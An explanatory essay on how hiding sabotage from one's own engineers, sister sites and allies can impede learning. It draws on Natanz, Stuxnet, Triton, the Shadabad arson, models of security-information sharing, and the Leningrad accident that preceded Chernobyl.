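# What it costs to hide sabotage from one's own institutions and allies

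## What does it mean to hide sabotage from one's own side?

Sabotage is deliberate damage that stops a facility, machine, program or project from working. A government or company that suffers it must decide whether to tell the outside world, which includes the attacker, and separately whether to tell its own side, meaning the engineers who repair the damage, other sites with the same equipment, regulators and allies. After an explosion at its Natanz uranium enrichment plant on 2 July 2020, Iran publicly played the event down and took more than seven weeks to call it sabotage. What it told its own engineers is much harder to establish.

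### Natanz and the people who run it

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for a weapon. At Natanz, Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. Each one spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a very fast rotor. The heavier molecules drift to the wall, and the gas nearer the axis, now slightly enriched, passes to another machine. Because one centrifuge enriches the gas so little, Iran links them in groups called cascades, with 164 machines each in the older layout. Rotors spinning this fast tolerate little imbalance and also break in normal use, so sabotage is easily mistaken for a faulty part.

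The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) runs the Natanz plant, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, visited regularly in 2020. In 2021 several security and intelligence bodies under the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, guarded it, according to MEMRI's *Mutual Accusations In Iran* (2021). The Media Line's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guard Forms ‘Command Center’ To Protect Nuclear Facilities* reports that the Guards confirmed in March 2022 that they had set up a command centre for this work. So the people who investigate an attack on Natanz and the people who keep its centrifuges running largely work for different organisations, and the investigators' findings have to reach the operators before they can help the plant.

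Israel and the United States bombed Natanz openly in June 2025, and the United States did so again in March 2026. The relevant attacks here are the earlier covert ones, because the cause of an air raid is hard to hide.

### What Iran said in the summer of 2020

The building that exploded on 2 July was used to assemble advanced centrifuges. The AEOI described an incident in a shed under construction, and later that day an unnamed security official said there was no evidence of sabotage. By the next afternoon, the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top security body, said it had determined the main cause. It would announce the cause at "a proper time" because of "some security considerations", according to *Cause of incident at Natanz nuclear site identified* (2020) from Press TV, Iran's state-run English-language broadcaster. On 5 July a nuclear official conceded significant damage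 that could slow the development of advanced centrifuges, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hints a cyber attack caused fire at nuclear facility* (2020) reported.

Behrouz Kamalvandi, the AEOI's spokesman, first called the blast sabotage on 23 August, according to Radio Farda's *Iran Admits June Explosion At Nuclear Facility Was 'Sabotage'* (2020). AFP's *Iran says 'sabotage' caused Natanz nuclear site blast* (2020) reports the same confirmation. On 6 September, he said security bodies had identified the culprits and knew their motives and methods, but he declined to name the culprits, according to *AEOI Spokesman* (2020) from IRNA, the state news agency. The Iran Primer, a reference site of the United States Institute of Peace, gives only the later date for the confirmation.

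The denial was never very disciplined. The Iran Primer notes that within hours of the explosion, IRNA was accusing Israel and the United States of crossing "red lines", while officials still spoke of an accident.

All of this is public denial, which means telling the outside world that no attack happened or that it did little harm. Internal concealment means keeping an attack, its cause or its method from people on one's own side who could use the knowledge. The statements of that summer do not establish that this happened, and the announcement of 3 July is, if anything, weak evidence against it. The council's spokesman said that experts "from different sectors" had examined several hypotheses and settled on a cause, so within about two days some Iranian specialists had an answer that the public lacked. He did not say whether they included anyone who assembled centrifuges.

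Kamalvandi's statement on 23 August is just as ambiguous. He said security officials would explain in due time how the explosion took place and with what material. The AEOI may have known the answer but lacked permission to give it, or the security services may have kept it from the agency even though the agency's own building had burned.

Late on 2 July, Iran told the regulator, the IAEA, that a fire had been quickly extinguished, that the building held no nuclear material, and that the cause was "not yet known". A day later, Iran's security council said it knew the cause. Both statements may have been honest, since investigators can learn a lot in a day. Iran would have concealed the cause only if it already knew when it reported the fire, or if it found out the next day and didn't update the inspectors. The agency's brief statement doesn't show whether either happened.

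### What a victim can hide, and from whom

A victim can hide that an attack happened, what caused the damage, or how the attacker did it, and can disclose some of these while hiding others. By the end of August 2020, Iran had acknowledged the attack and an explosion but was still withholding the method.

Hiding the attack itself usually takes a cover story that gives an innocent cause, such as a gas leak. On 26 June 2020, six days before the Natanz explosion, a blast lit up the sky near Tehran. The defence ministry blamed leaking gas tanks at the Parchin military base, and state television showed the charred tanks. The Iran Primer recounts that satellite images placed the explosion at the Khojir missile plant instead. The false location doesn't prove that the blast was an attack, because a government has reasons to lie about an ordinary accident at a secret missile plant. Israeli intelligence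 officials told the New York Times that they had not concluded whether it was an accident or sabotage. The false location also would not have fooled anyone who worked at Khojir.

The table shows what each group loses when it does not learn a fact. A sister facility is another site that uses the same equipment, software, suppliers or procedures as the one under attack.

| Who is left in the dark | If they do not know there was an attack | If they do not know what caused the damage | If they do not know how it was done |
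|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Cannot press for a response, or ask who failed to prevent it | Cannot judge how serious the loss is | Loses little of practical use |
| The site's engineers | Look for a fault in their own work | Repair or replace the wrong part | Cannot check the surviving equipment for the same tampering |
| Sister facilities | See no reason to raise their guard | Cannot tell whether they have the same weakness | Cannot search for the same device, code or supplier |
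| Regulators | Record an accident | Draw the wrong safety lesson | Cannot give other operators a useful warning |
| Allies | Go on trusting a shared supplier or network | Cannot tell whether shared equipment is sound | Cannot look for the same route into their own sites |

The public mostly wants to know whether sabotage happened, while engineers mostly need to know how it was done. A government can publicly admit that saboteurs struck without telling maintenance crews what to look for. It can also share part of the method without admitting that anything happened, for example by ordering staff to scan every heavy delivery with a stronger X-ray machine.

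People can disagree about who counts as "one's own side". A regulator normally does. But Iran International's *Iran's Sensitive Nuclear Site Was Target Of five Explosions* reports that Fereydoon Abbasi, who headed the AEOI from 2011 to 2013, has repeated the Iranian claim that "some inspectors" from the IAEA may have played a part in sabotage. An official who believes this, rightly or wrongly, will assume that anything he tells the IAEA also reaches the attacker.

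### Why victims keep quiet

Nearly all the usual motives for hiding sabotage were present in Iran in 2020. Admitting sabotage creates pressure to retaliate. The country's top civil defence official had said that Tehran would strike back if investigators proved sabotage, so confirming it would have meant either acting or backing down. Sexton and Vatanka (2020), in *What’s behind the wave of mysterious incidents in Iran?*, an analysis for the Middle East Institute in Washington, suggest that the attackers may even have wanted to provoke a response. They put more weight on embarrassment, since admitting that foreign services had recruited insiders would make the state look easy to infiltrate and might encourage further defections. Silence can also protect an investigation, because suspects who learn what the police know can run or destroy evidence. It can keep the attacker from learning how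 much damage was done, but only if nobody can photograph the damage. *Mysterious Fire and Explosion in the New Natanz Advanced Centrifuge Assembly Facility*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, describes how analysts compared the AEOI's picture of the "shed" at Natanz with commercial satellite images. The institute later estimated that the explosion had destroyed nearly three-quarters of the main assembly hall. Another motive is to avoid blame. When Guards-linked officials and media played down a later attack, in June 2021, Critical Threats, an American research project, judged that they were probably deflecting blame from the Guards.

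Most of these are reasons for public denial. They give an organisation little reason to keep its own engineers uninformed, except that a secret leaks more easily when more people know it. Two of them also justify internal secrecy if the attacker may have an insider, a person with authorised access who helps knowingly or not, because an engineer who needs the investigators' findings might also be the person who would pass them on. Iran International's *Iran Spokesman Says 'Internal Elements' Suspected In Natanz Explosion* suggests that Iran had this worry in 2020. Embarrassment can also lead people to hide details within an organisation. Abbasi said on television in April 2021 that the explosives had come in with a heavy table used for balancing centrifuges, and he blamed negligence by the officials who check incoming equipment, according to a transcript from MEMRI (2021). Officials in that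 position have a personal reason to keep the details from colleagues and superiors, regardless of the national interest.

### Three alleged costs, and what would count as evidence

Hiding sabotage from one's own side is said to do three kinds of harm: it keeps people from learning from attacks, leaves facilities exposed and causes engineers to be mistrusted. Each claim needs its own kind of proof, and a list of repeated attacks isn't enough to prove any of them.

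One claimed harm of hiding sabotage is that lessons are lost, because people who could have found the true fault never receive the facts and so fix something else. Good evidence would be a dated record showing that somebody in the organisation already knew of the sabotage while engineers were still hunting for an innocent fault or replacing sound parts. A second failure from the same cause would strengthen the evidence, but a second attack by a different method would not, because even a fully briefed site can fall to a new trick. Sexton and Vatanka argue that researchers have studied Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, so thoroughly that nobody could simply reuse the same flaws, and a second cyberattack would have to start with expensive new ones. If that is right, wide knowledge of a method does not stop an attacker, but it does force him to spend money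 on new flaws.

For exposed facilities, the order of events matters most. The attacker must have used the same weakness at another site after the earlier victim understood the method and before anyone passed on a warning. The warning must also have been one that the other site could act on. Advice to be careful would probably have changed nothing if people there were already nervous.

Mistrust of engineers is harder still to trace to secrecy. The evidence would be interrogations, dismissals or arrests over failures that later proved to be sabotage, at a time when someone senior already knew the real cause. But candour also breeds suspicion. Members of parliament who visited Natanz after the 2020 explosion concluded that there had been a "security breach", and open talk of "internal elements" followed. Where an insider did help, some suspicion of staff is correct. The cost of secrecy would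 be the suspicion that fell on the wrong people because investigators, or the managers above them, lacked facts that someone else had.

### Why outsiders seldom see it

Internal concealment is hard to observe from outside. Satellite images can show a burnt roof, but not who received the investigators' findings. Outsiders have to rely on leaks, trials, memoirs and interviews, mostly from people with something to defend, and it is easy to read too much into them. In the same 2021 interview, Abbasi said he did not have all the details about the table. He had left the AEOI eight years earlier and by then chaired parliament's energy committee, so there may have been no particular reason to brief him. His remark doesn't necessarily mean that the security services had shut him out.

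One leak does offer a view of how news of an attack travelled inside the Iranian state. Kazemi's *How A Secret Atomic Workshop In Iran Went Up In Flames* draws on judicial and intelligence files that hackers gave to Iran International, an exile broadcaster. The files describe an arson at an AEOI workshop in the Shadabad district of Tehran a few weeks after the Natanz explosion. An anonymous man posing as a disgruntled creditor paid about $10,000 for the job, and nine people took part. They tied up the guard and set fire to equipment, apparently without knowing who owned it. The files' provenance calls for caution, and the article dates the fire to both late July and early August.

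If the files are genuine, Iran said nothing in public about the fire or the workshop, and the IAEA told Iran International that it had no information about the location. But the news circulated widely among Iranian judges and intelligence officers. The Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, reviewed a report and issued a directive on punishment, and the judiciary, the Ministry of Intelligence and the AEOI exchanged hundreds of letters.

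In the same files, an AEOI official complained on 9 August 2020 that colleagues had equipped and opened the workshop without the knowledge of the agency's own deputy for nuclear protection and security. If so, they hid the facility from those responsible for guarding it before any attack took place. The complaint is hard to reconcile with a document in which the intelligence ministry had warned the nuclear protection department about safeguarding the same warehouse in September 2019, and officials writing after a fire have a strong motive to say that nobody told them. After the arson, the ministry found that the workshop lacked proper surveillance cameras and had a main door that was easy to open.

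A warning about the Natanz attack would not have stopped the one at Shadabad, even though both struck the same agency within weeks, because the methods were too different. One attack used hired men with weapons, and the other used explosives inside a table. Shadabad had also received its own warning ten months earlier. Kazemi's account leaves out what technicians at the AEOI's other workshops heard about the fire, and whether anyone told them to check their doors.

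## How does secrecy keep the victim from learning what went wrong?

To learn from an attack, people at the damaged site have to notice that something unusual happened, preserve the evidence, find the cause, fix it and check that the fix worked. A victim who hides the sabotage from them can disrupt any of these steps.

### From damage to lesson

Whether staff notice an attack depends on what they expect. Where machines often break, staff will treat another failure as routine unless somebody has warned them of sabotage. A technician who believes a controller has failed will cut the power, replace the controller and send the old one away for repair, and any of these steps may erase the traces of tampering. Managers also choose investigators to suit the supposed cause, so a suspected valve fault goes to a mechanic and may never reach anyone who can read malicious code.

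A wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong repair. Staff who are told that equipment is faulty replace it, but if an attacker has altered the software that controls it, the new equipment breaks too. The final check may miss the mistake, because if the attack runs only once a month, a useless repair seems to work for weeks.

A government that uses a cover story to deceive foreigners can also mislead its own engineers without meaning to. Maintenance crews follow the news too, and they may have no better account of what happened.

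Misdiagnosis means mistaking sabotage for an accident or bad work, or an accident for sabotage. An honest misdiagnosis misdirects repairs just as a cover story does, and is easier to document. In the Stuxnet attack on Natanz and the 2017 Triton attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant, the attackers seem to have done most of the deceiving. Both cases show what happens when engineers have a false idea of the cause, but neither proves that they got it from their own leaders.

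### How Stuxnet misled the operators

Stuxnet is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, though neither has openly admitted it. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a technical study of the code, describes two attacks that deceived the operators in different ways.

The older version of Stuxnet raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges by taking over the industrial controllers, the small computers that open and close a plant's valves. The code recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them to the control room in a loop while it closed the valves through which gas left the cascade. Gas kept flowing in, so the pressure rose and put more strain on the rotors. The relief valves also stayed shut, probably because the code had falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors. Somebody submitted a sample of the code to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious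 files, in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time.

In 2009 the attackers introduced a simpler method, which changed the speed of the rotors. The code was written to raise their speed from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later, it was to slow them almost to a standstill and bring them back up to speed, over fifty minutes. A rotor vibrates as it passes through certain speeds and can break each time.

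According to Langner, this second attack suspended the plant's own control program, so the speed values in the controller's memory stopped updating. Rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, so the frozen values looked right. Many accounts claim that this attack also replayed recorded readings, but Langner says they are wrong.

Langner infers that the attackers deliberately limited the damage. They could have let the pressure rise until the gas turned solid, which would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. Making rotors wear out early was safer because rotors at the plant broke anyway.

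Iran had designed the plant to tolerate centrifuge failures. When a centrifuge started to vibrate, valves cut it off from the rest of the cascade, and staff replaced it while the other machines kept running. The control screens showed each isolated machine as a grey dot, and these dots were so ordinary that they appear in official press photographs of a presidential visit in 2008.

### How many centrifuges broke?

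The usual estimate is that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. It comes from Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, an Institute for Science and International Security study based on the IAEA's quarterly inspection reports. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected the centrifuges in 11 of the 18 cascades in module A26, one section of the plant. Albright and his colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines in late 2009 or early 2010, "implying that these centrifuges broke".

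Officials close to the IAEA said that up to ten per cent of the centrifuges at Natanz could fail in a normal year. The plant had 8,692 installed at the peak, so normal wear might have destroyed up to about 870 in twelve months. A loss of 1,000 within a few months is well above that rate.

Stuxnet is a plausible explanation for the failures, but Albright and colleagues did not treat it as proven. They could not confirm that Natanz used the makes of frequency converter (the device that sets a motor's speed) that the worm targets, and they doubted that the motors had time to reach the speeds the code specified. A bad batch of parts could also have caused the failures, though that would not explain why the machines in A26 ran for months first. Langner says nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers the worm infected. The figure of 1,000 is therefore an estimate of how many machines Iran replaced,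 and Stuxnet probably broke an unknown share of them.

The engineers at Natanz had much better data on the breakages, but before the summer of 2010 they may have had no reason to connect them with a computer worm. Langner compares their position to "chasing a demon in the machine". They could also replace broken centrifuges easily. By his count, Iran had about 5,000 spares in the summer of 2010, and each one that staff connected to an infected controller exposed another rotor to the worm. A cover story about faulty parts would have led staff to make the same replacements. But neither Langner nor Albright and colleagues report that anyone at Natanz told such a story, and the engineers could easily have reached the wrong conclusion without one.

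### Outsiders find the worm

In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus firm in Belarus, found Stuxnet on a customer's computer in Iran. According to Langner, the firm "practically stumbled over" it. The attackers had made the newer version much more conspicuous. It copied itself across networks and USB sticks, used several previously unknown flaws in Windows, and carried stolen certificates that made it look like legitimate software. Any antivirus researcher could tell that it was unusual. Foreign specialists, including Langner's firm and the American security company Symantec, then worked out what it did and published their findings.

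Iran seems to have learned a good deal from foreign research. A former member of the country's computer emergency response team told Langner that the team did no testing of its own in 2010 and followed that research instead. This is one person's recollection of one team, and the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) may have had its own investigators.

Iranian officials' statements later that year don't show when they learned of the attack. On 23 November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the AEOI, said that Westerners had sent a virus to the nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", and that Iranian vigilance had prevented any harm. Within a week President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Albright and colleagues could not establish when Iran first learned that Natanz might be under cyberattack.

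If Salehi's people recognised the virus when it arrived in 2009, some officials knew of an attack while staff were replacing centrifuges that winter. If the staff had not been told, that would strongly suggest internal concealment. But the date Salehi gave was for the attack, and he may have worked it out later, perhaps from the foreign reports.

### What would a closed programme have learned, and when?

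Even if no infected file had left Iran and no foreigner had published anything, Langner thinks that experienced engineers would eventually have detected the rotor-speed attack, because it blocked the normal control program for up to an hour at a time. Staff might also have heard it, since the pitch of 164 centrifuges changes when they slow down together, although people in the cascade hall wore ear protection.

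Confirming the suspicion would have been easy. An infected monitoring computer queried the controllers every five seconds for data that should not have existed, and Langner says that a proper analysis would have exposed this within hours. Searching the engineering computers for a single file name would also have revealed the infection to someone who knew the name. It was harder to suspect the controllers in the first place, because the visible problem was a broken rotor. A closed programme would have had to do so without outside help, and there is no good way to estimate whether that would have taken another month or another three years.

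Iran might never have found Stuxnet's pressure attack. Langner believes that researchers identified the older code only because the later version, which was easier to detect, still contained it. Openness also has limits, since antivirus companies had access to a sample on VirusTotal from 2007 and did not recognize it.

Iran's engineers knew what foreign researchers had to guess. One of the main clues linking Stuxnet to Natanz was a motor frequency in the code, 1,064 hertz. Albright and colleagues recognised it because in 2008 a government official had given them the same figure for Iran's centrifuges. The IAEA had never seen the plant's control equipment closely enough to identify the controllers. An engineer from Natanz who saw the number would have recognised it immediately. Combining the foreign analysis with Iranian knowledge of the plant could have quickly settled questions that outsiders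 were still debating in December.

In mid-November 2010, Iran briefly halted enrichment at Natanz without giving a reason. Albright and colleagues suggest that it may have been clearing out the worm, or that damage had forced the stop. If it was a clean-up, it came five months after the worm was discovered in Belarus. Albright and colleagues did not know whether the plant's computers were clean afterwards, so outsiders cannot tell whether Iran checked its repair.

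Iran's secrecy about its own programme had already made diagnosis harder. Siemens, which made the controllers, had stopped selling them to Iran, and any that Iran bought later must have come through smugglers. Operators who rely on smuggled equipment can't easily ask the manufacturer why it is behaving strangely.

### Triton, and the shutdown that nobody explained

Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on the Saudi Red Sea coast, had access to the manufacturer of its safety controllers, but this did not save it when attackers broke into them in 2017. The controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex, automatically shut down part of the plant when conditions become dangerous. The malware is known as Triton or Trisis.

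One Saturday evening in June, a controller tripped and stopped part of the plant. Julian Gutmanis, who later helped investigate the attack, said in January 2019 that the inquiry into the shutdown looked for mechanical and engineering causes and did not include a cybersecurity analysis (CyberScoop, *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented*, 2019). The inquiry blamed a malfunction, and the plant restarted. The attackers stayed in the network and ran their programs several more times.

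In early August the safety systems shut down part of the complex again. E&E News, which reconstructed the case from interviews and unpublished documents, reports that the engineers in the control room saw nothing abnormal on their screens. This time the investigators looked further and found the malware, which had affected six controllers, compared with one in June. Each outage lasted about a week.

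Accounts differ on who made the mistake in June. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Gutmanis says that Schneider collected logs, studied the data in its laboratory and addressed what it thought was a mechanical problem. Schneider replied that it had not been on site to review the controllers. It said that the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory in California, and that nobody at the plant had suspected a cyberattack. But E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists ran tests at the plant.

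Schneider says the processors' memory was wiped when they lost power, so the laboratory could no longer have found evidence of the attack. The laboratory tested the hardware, found no fault and sent the parts back. That result should have worried people more than it did, because a safety system had stopped a plant that can release toxic gas, and if the hardware was sound, the shutdown was still unexplained.

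None of these accounts suggests that anybody was hiding sabotage in June. People assumed that the hardware had failed and investigated accordingly. If a manager had known of an attack and told them to look for a hardware fault, they would have investigated the same way, so Triton gives a rough idea of the harm a cover story can do: two more months with the attackers inside and a second week-long outage.

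Restrictions on information did affect the investigation after August. Gutmanis was on the team from Saudi Aramco, a part-owner of the plant, that found the malware. He says the team shared its findings with Schneider, the controllers' maker, but got little back, and first heard Schneider's analysis when the company presented it at a conference in January 2018. He also says Schneider did not tell the responders about a detection tool it was about to release. Schneider says the plant had instructed it to speak only to FireEye, the security firm in charge of the response. If so, the plant's own rule kept the Aramco team from learning what Schneider had found. Neither side claims that this delayed the clean-up.

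Petro Rabigh was also lucky. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), an American analysis of the incident, explains that the August shutdown happened because the altered code failed a validation check in the controller. Sources told E&E News that the attackers had not meant to cause a shutdown. Stuxnet, too, came to light after its makers became less careful. Victims who rely on such mistakes to discover sabotage will learn only about the less careful attacks.

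### How secretive organisations learn

Organisations that work in secret can fail to learn even when no enemy is deceiving them. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan investigated dangerous incidents with American nuclear weapons and found that lack of understanding, political manoeuvring and sometimes cover-ups had limited what anyone learned from them.

Sagan tested two theories against cases such as the Cuban missile crisis and a bomber accident at Thule in Greenland, as Robertson's review of *The Limits of Safety* explains. High-reliability theory holds that good design and management can prevent serious accidents, as they are said to do on American aircraft carriers. Normal accident theory holds that serious accidents in hazardous industries are rare but inevitable. Sagan also examined a 1973 nuclear alert to see whether the military had learned from the earlier cases, but he was an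 outsider working two decades after the alert.

Sagan's abstract for a conference paper, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons why such organisations remain unsafe. They are so complex that extra safety devices can introduce hidden failures, their systems are so closely linked that one failure quickly causes others, and their members have "parochial interests" that hinder learning from accidents. One such interest is avoiding blame, and secrecy keeps out people who might contradict a self-serving report.

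Sagan's cases were accidents and near-accidents. Sabotage probably makes the problem worse, because it gives managers a respectable reason for secrecy. A manager who withholds the details of an ordinary accident looks evasive, but after an attack he can say he is protecting the investigation, and his colleagues can't easily tell whether he is also protecting himself.

Secrecy can damage planning in the same way. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, an online essay, argues that American nuclear war planners in the 1950s were poorly coordinated and left many known effects of the weapons out of their plans. The essay blames this partly on secrecy and taboo, which kept ideas from spreading between parts of the government, so each group made mistakes that better feedback would have caught.

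Reporting more incidents can help a victim learn what went wrong, but it is not enough. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, argues that encouraging people to report more incidents starts a cycle of improvement that makes later incidents less severe. But one of his own examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. A presidential commission found that NASA and the company that designed the faulty seal had not responded adequately to internal warnings about it. So evidence that a victim told its engineers about an attack would not prove that it learned anything.

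### Can a closed team learn?

Defenders of secrecy can reasonably reply that none of the five steps requires the public, a foreign antivirus firm or even most of the staff. A small team can carry out all five in secret if it has the right skills, sees all the evidence and can order repairs.

Events at Natanz partly support this. Iran's engineers faced constant centrifuge failures and apparently worked out for themselves how to keep the cascades running, with a relief valve for every stage. Langner doubts that this design came from the Pakistani network that had supplied the original centrifuges. Slayton's cost-benefit analysis of Stuxnet in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) found that whether attack or defence has the advantage depends heavily on the skill of the organisations on each side, and that attackers lose some of that advantage when the target is physical machinery.

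The skills needed to diagnose sabotage are rarely all in one place. Diagnosing Stuxnet took knowledge of Windows malware, Siemens controllers and centrifuges. Natanz had plenty of centrifuge experts, but the people who first recognised the malware worked in Belarus. A closed programme can try to hire every kind of expert in advance, which is expensive and requires guessing what the next attack will look like. Otherwise it has to give up some of its secrecy by bringing in outsiders after the damage.

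Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, has argued that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), she calls the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive". Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* sets out her reasoning. The IAEA's figures show the plant's performance rising every year, including the period of the supposed damage. The attack also made Iran protect its nuclear facilities more carefully, which would make later cyberattacks harder. And Iran could continue quietly while the rest of the world believed that its programme had suffered a major setback.

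Barzashka's case against serious long-term damage is fairly convincing. Even Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto, quoted in a Cato Institute paper, credits Stuxnet with "a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate" at best. But equipment could still have broken while output rose. Albright and colleagues found that in the months after February 2010 Iran had to feed proportionally more gas into its cascades to get the same product, which suggests that the cascades were running inefficiently, for whatever reason. Barzashka accepts that output might have grown faster without the worm.

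The claim about better defences is plausible but harder to check, and it would apply mainly to cyberattacks, since careful handling of USB sticks does not stop explosives. It also depends on Iran having found out about the worm. According to Datamation's *Report Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran’s Nuclear Capabilities*, part of her argument is that Stuxnet exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Much of that exposure came from foreign researchers who published how the code worked. A programme that had kept all its infected computers to itself would have had to find the same weaknesses unaided. Iran could also have gained the advantage of letting the world overestimate the damage while telling its own engineers everything.

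## How does one victim's silence leave other facilities and allies exposed?

A victim that has worked out how saboteurs got in can usually repair its own site without telling anyone else. If its sister facilities have the same flaw, the attacker can exploit it there too until they fix it. Whether they learn of the flaw in time depends largely on the first victim, which has already suffered its loss and gains little by warning them.

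### What a warning is worth

Suppose saboteurs damage one facility through a weakness it shares with nine others, then attack those nine one after another. Assume each attack succeeds with probability 0.6 if the site has had no warning, and 0.1 if its staff have acted on a warning. The expected further loss is 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 facilities without warnings and 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 with them. Warning the other sites therefore saves 4.5 facilities on average, none of which belongs to the first victim. Yet the first victim alone faces the consequences of disclosure, such as embarrassment, awkward questions from regulators and perhaps the end of a few careers.

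If disclosure harms the victim as much as losing half a facility, a victim that considers only its own interests will stay silent, even though its warning would save the other facilities nine times that loss. The net gain across all ten would be equivalent to 4.0 facilities.

Before the attack, the same managers would probably have favoured disclosure. Suppose each of the ten facilities is equally likely to be hit first. Under a rule requiring the first victim to warn the rest, each has a one-in-ten chance of losing 0.5 of a facility, an average loss of 0.05. Each also has a nine-in-ten chance of cutting its risk by 0.5, an average gain of 0.45. All ten should therefore accept the rule, but the first one hit will then want to break it. So a promise to share warnings is most useful if the facilities make it before anyone knows which will be hit first, and if somebody can enforce it afterwards.

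These numbers are assumptions, and the benefit depends heavily on two of them. If only three of the nine sites act on the warning, the expected loss is 3.9 and the saving falls from 4.5 to 1.5. If the saboteurs attack all ten sites at the same time, a warning from the first victim saves nothing. Both problems have occurred, in Denmark and Poland.

### Why companies free-ride

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) uses a simple model to show that companies may refuse to share information even when disclosure costs them nothing directly. At the time, the American government was encouraging industries to set up information-sharing centres (ISACs), through which firms in one sector exchange warnings about threats and incidents.

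In the model, two firms spend x₁ and x₂ on security. Each also shares a fraction of what it learns from that spending, θ₁ or θ₂, which ranges from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Firm 1's probability of a breach, P₁, falls as it spends more and as it receives more information from firm 2, measured by θ₂x₂. If a breach would cost it L₁, firm 1 chooses x₁ to minimize P₁L₁ + x₁. That sum does not include θ₁, because the information firm 1 shares protects only firm 2.

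Sharing can hurt the firm that does it. When firm 2 receives more help, it spends less on its own security, so it has less to share in return. In the simplest version of the model, a unit of shared spending protects a firm as much as a unit of its own spending. Firm 1 then spends (x₁* − θ₂x₂*) / (1 − θ₁θ₂), where x₁* and x₂* are what firms 1 and 2 would each have spent alone. The table applies this formula to two firms that would each have spent 100 alone.

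| What the firms share | Firm 1 spends | Firm 2 spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares anything | 100 | 100 |
| Each shares half | 67 | 67 |
| Firm 2 shares half, firm 1 shares nothing | 50 | 100 |

Both firms are equally well protected in every row. Each saves a third of its costs when both share information, but firm 1 saves more by taking firm 2's information and giving nothing back. Firm 2 then pays as much as it would alone, so it has no reason to keep sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither firm will share anything if both can choose freely. Their result assumes that neither firm profits when the other suffers a breach. Rivals who did profit would have a further reason to keep quiet.

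Sharing information does not always make a firm safer, because the firm may cut its own security spending by more than the shared information makes up for. In one numerical example, the probability of a breach rises by about 4 per cent even though the firm's total costs fall. A chemical company might accept that trade, but people who live next to its plant might not, and the company's costs don't include their losses.

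Gordon and colleagues suggest that a sharing centre could charge each member for the other members' losses and pay it a fixed subsidy in return. Each member would then treat the others' losses as its own. To set the charges correctly, the centre would have to know what every member stands to lose and how its spending affects its risk, which a secret weapons programme would be very unlikely to tell an outside body.

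Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a less gloomy result by adding customers to the model. Their two firms sell competing products. A firm that reports a breach to a sharing centre risks a leak that frightens buyers away, but buyers also trust a firm more if they know its competitor shares warnings with it. If this reassurance is strong enough, both firms share some information, but never all of it. They share less than would maximise their combined profits, and that level is itself lower than would be best for society. If sharing makes customers more nervous instead, the firms share nothing.

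In this model, one firm's openness encourages the other's. A firm that commits before its competitor joins shares more than it would if both decided at once, because it knows the competitor will respond in kind. A leaked admission also does less harm to a firm whose competitor is admitting breaches too.

A state enrichment plant has no customers to reassure, so it lacks the motive that keeps firms sharing security information in Gal-Or and Ghose's model. But one organisation may own all the plants. The AEOI would bear the loss if saboteurs hit a second of its sites, so free-riding between firms can't explain a failure to warn that site. A more likely explanation is that one official would take the blame for the first attack and another would suffer from the next.

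### Leningrad, Ignalina and Chernobyl

The clearest historical evidence that lessons can fail to reach sister facilities comes from an accident that damaged the first reactor at the Leningrad nuclear power plant in 1975. In retrospect, the accident had shown that a surge of power in one part of the core could damage the reactor. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design also used at Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded during a test on 26 April 1986. INSAG-7, a 1992 review of the disaster by safety advisers to the IAEA, concluded that the operating staff at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident. It attributed this to a lack of communication between the organisations that ran the plants.

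Part of the lesson reached Chernobyl as a rule. After 1975, Soviet regulations set limits on the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of control rods still holding back the reaction. Below 26 rods, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's former deputy chief engineer for operations, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff there and at other plants thought the limits were meant to help them distribute power evenly through the core. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in defending the operators, but the IAEA's advisers also found that the operators had misunderstood the rule. The operators didn't know that having too few rods in the core made the reactor far more prone to a runaway power surge. On the night of the accident, the margin fell below the limit, and the operator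 on duty probably didn't know its value.

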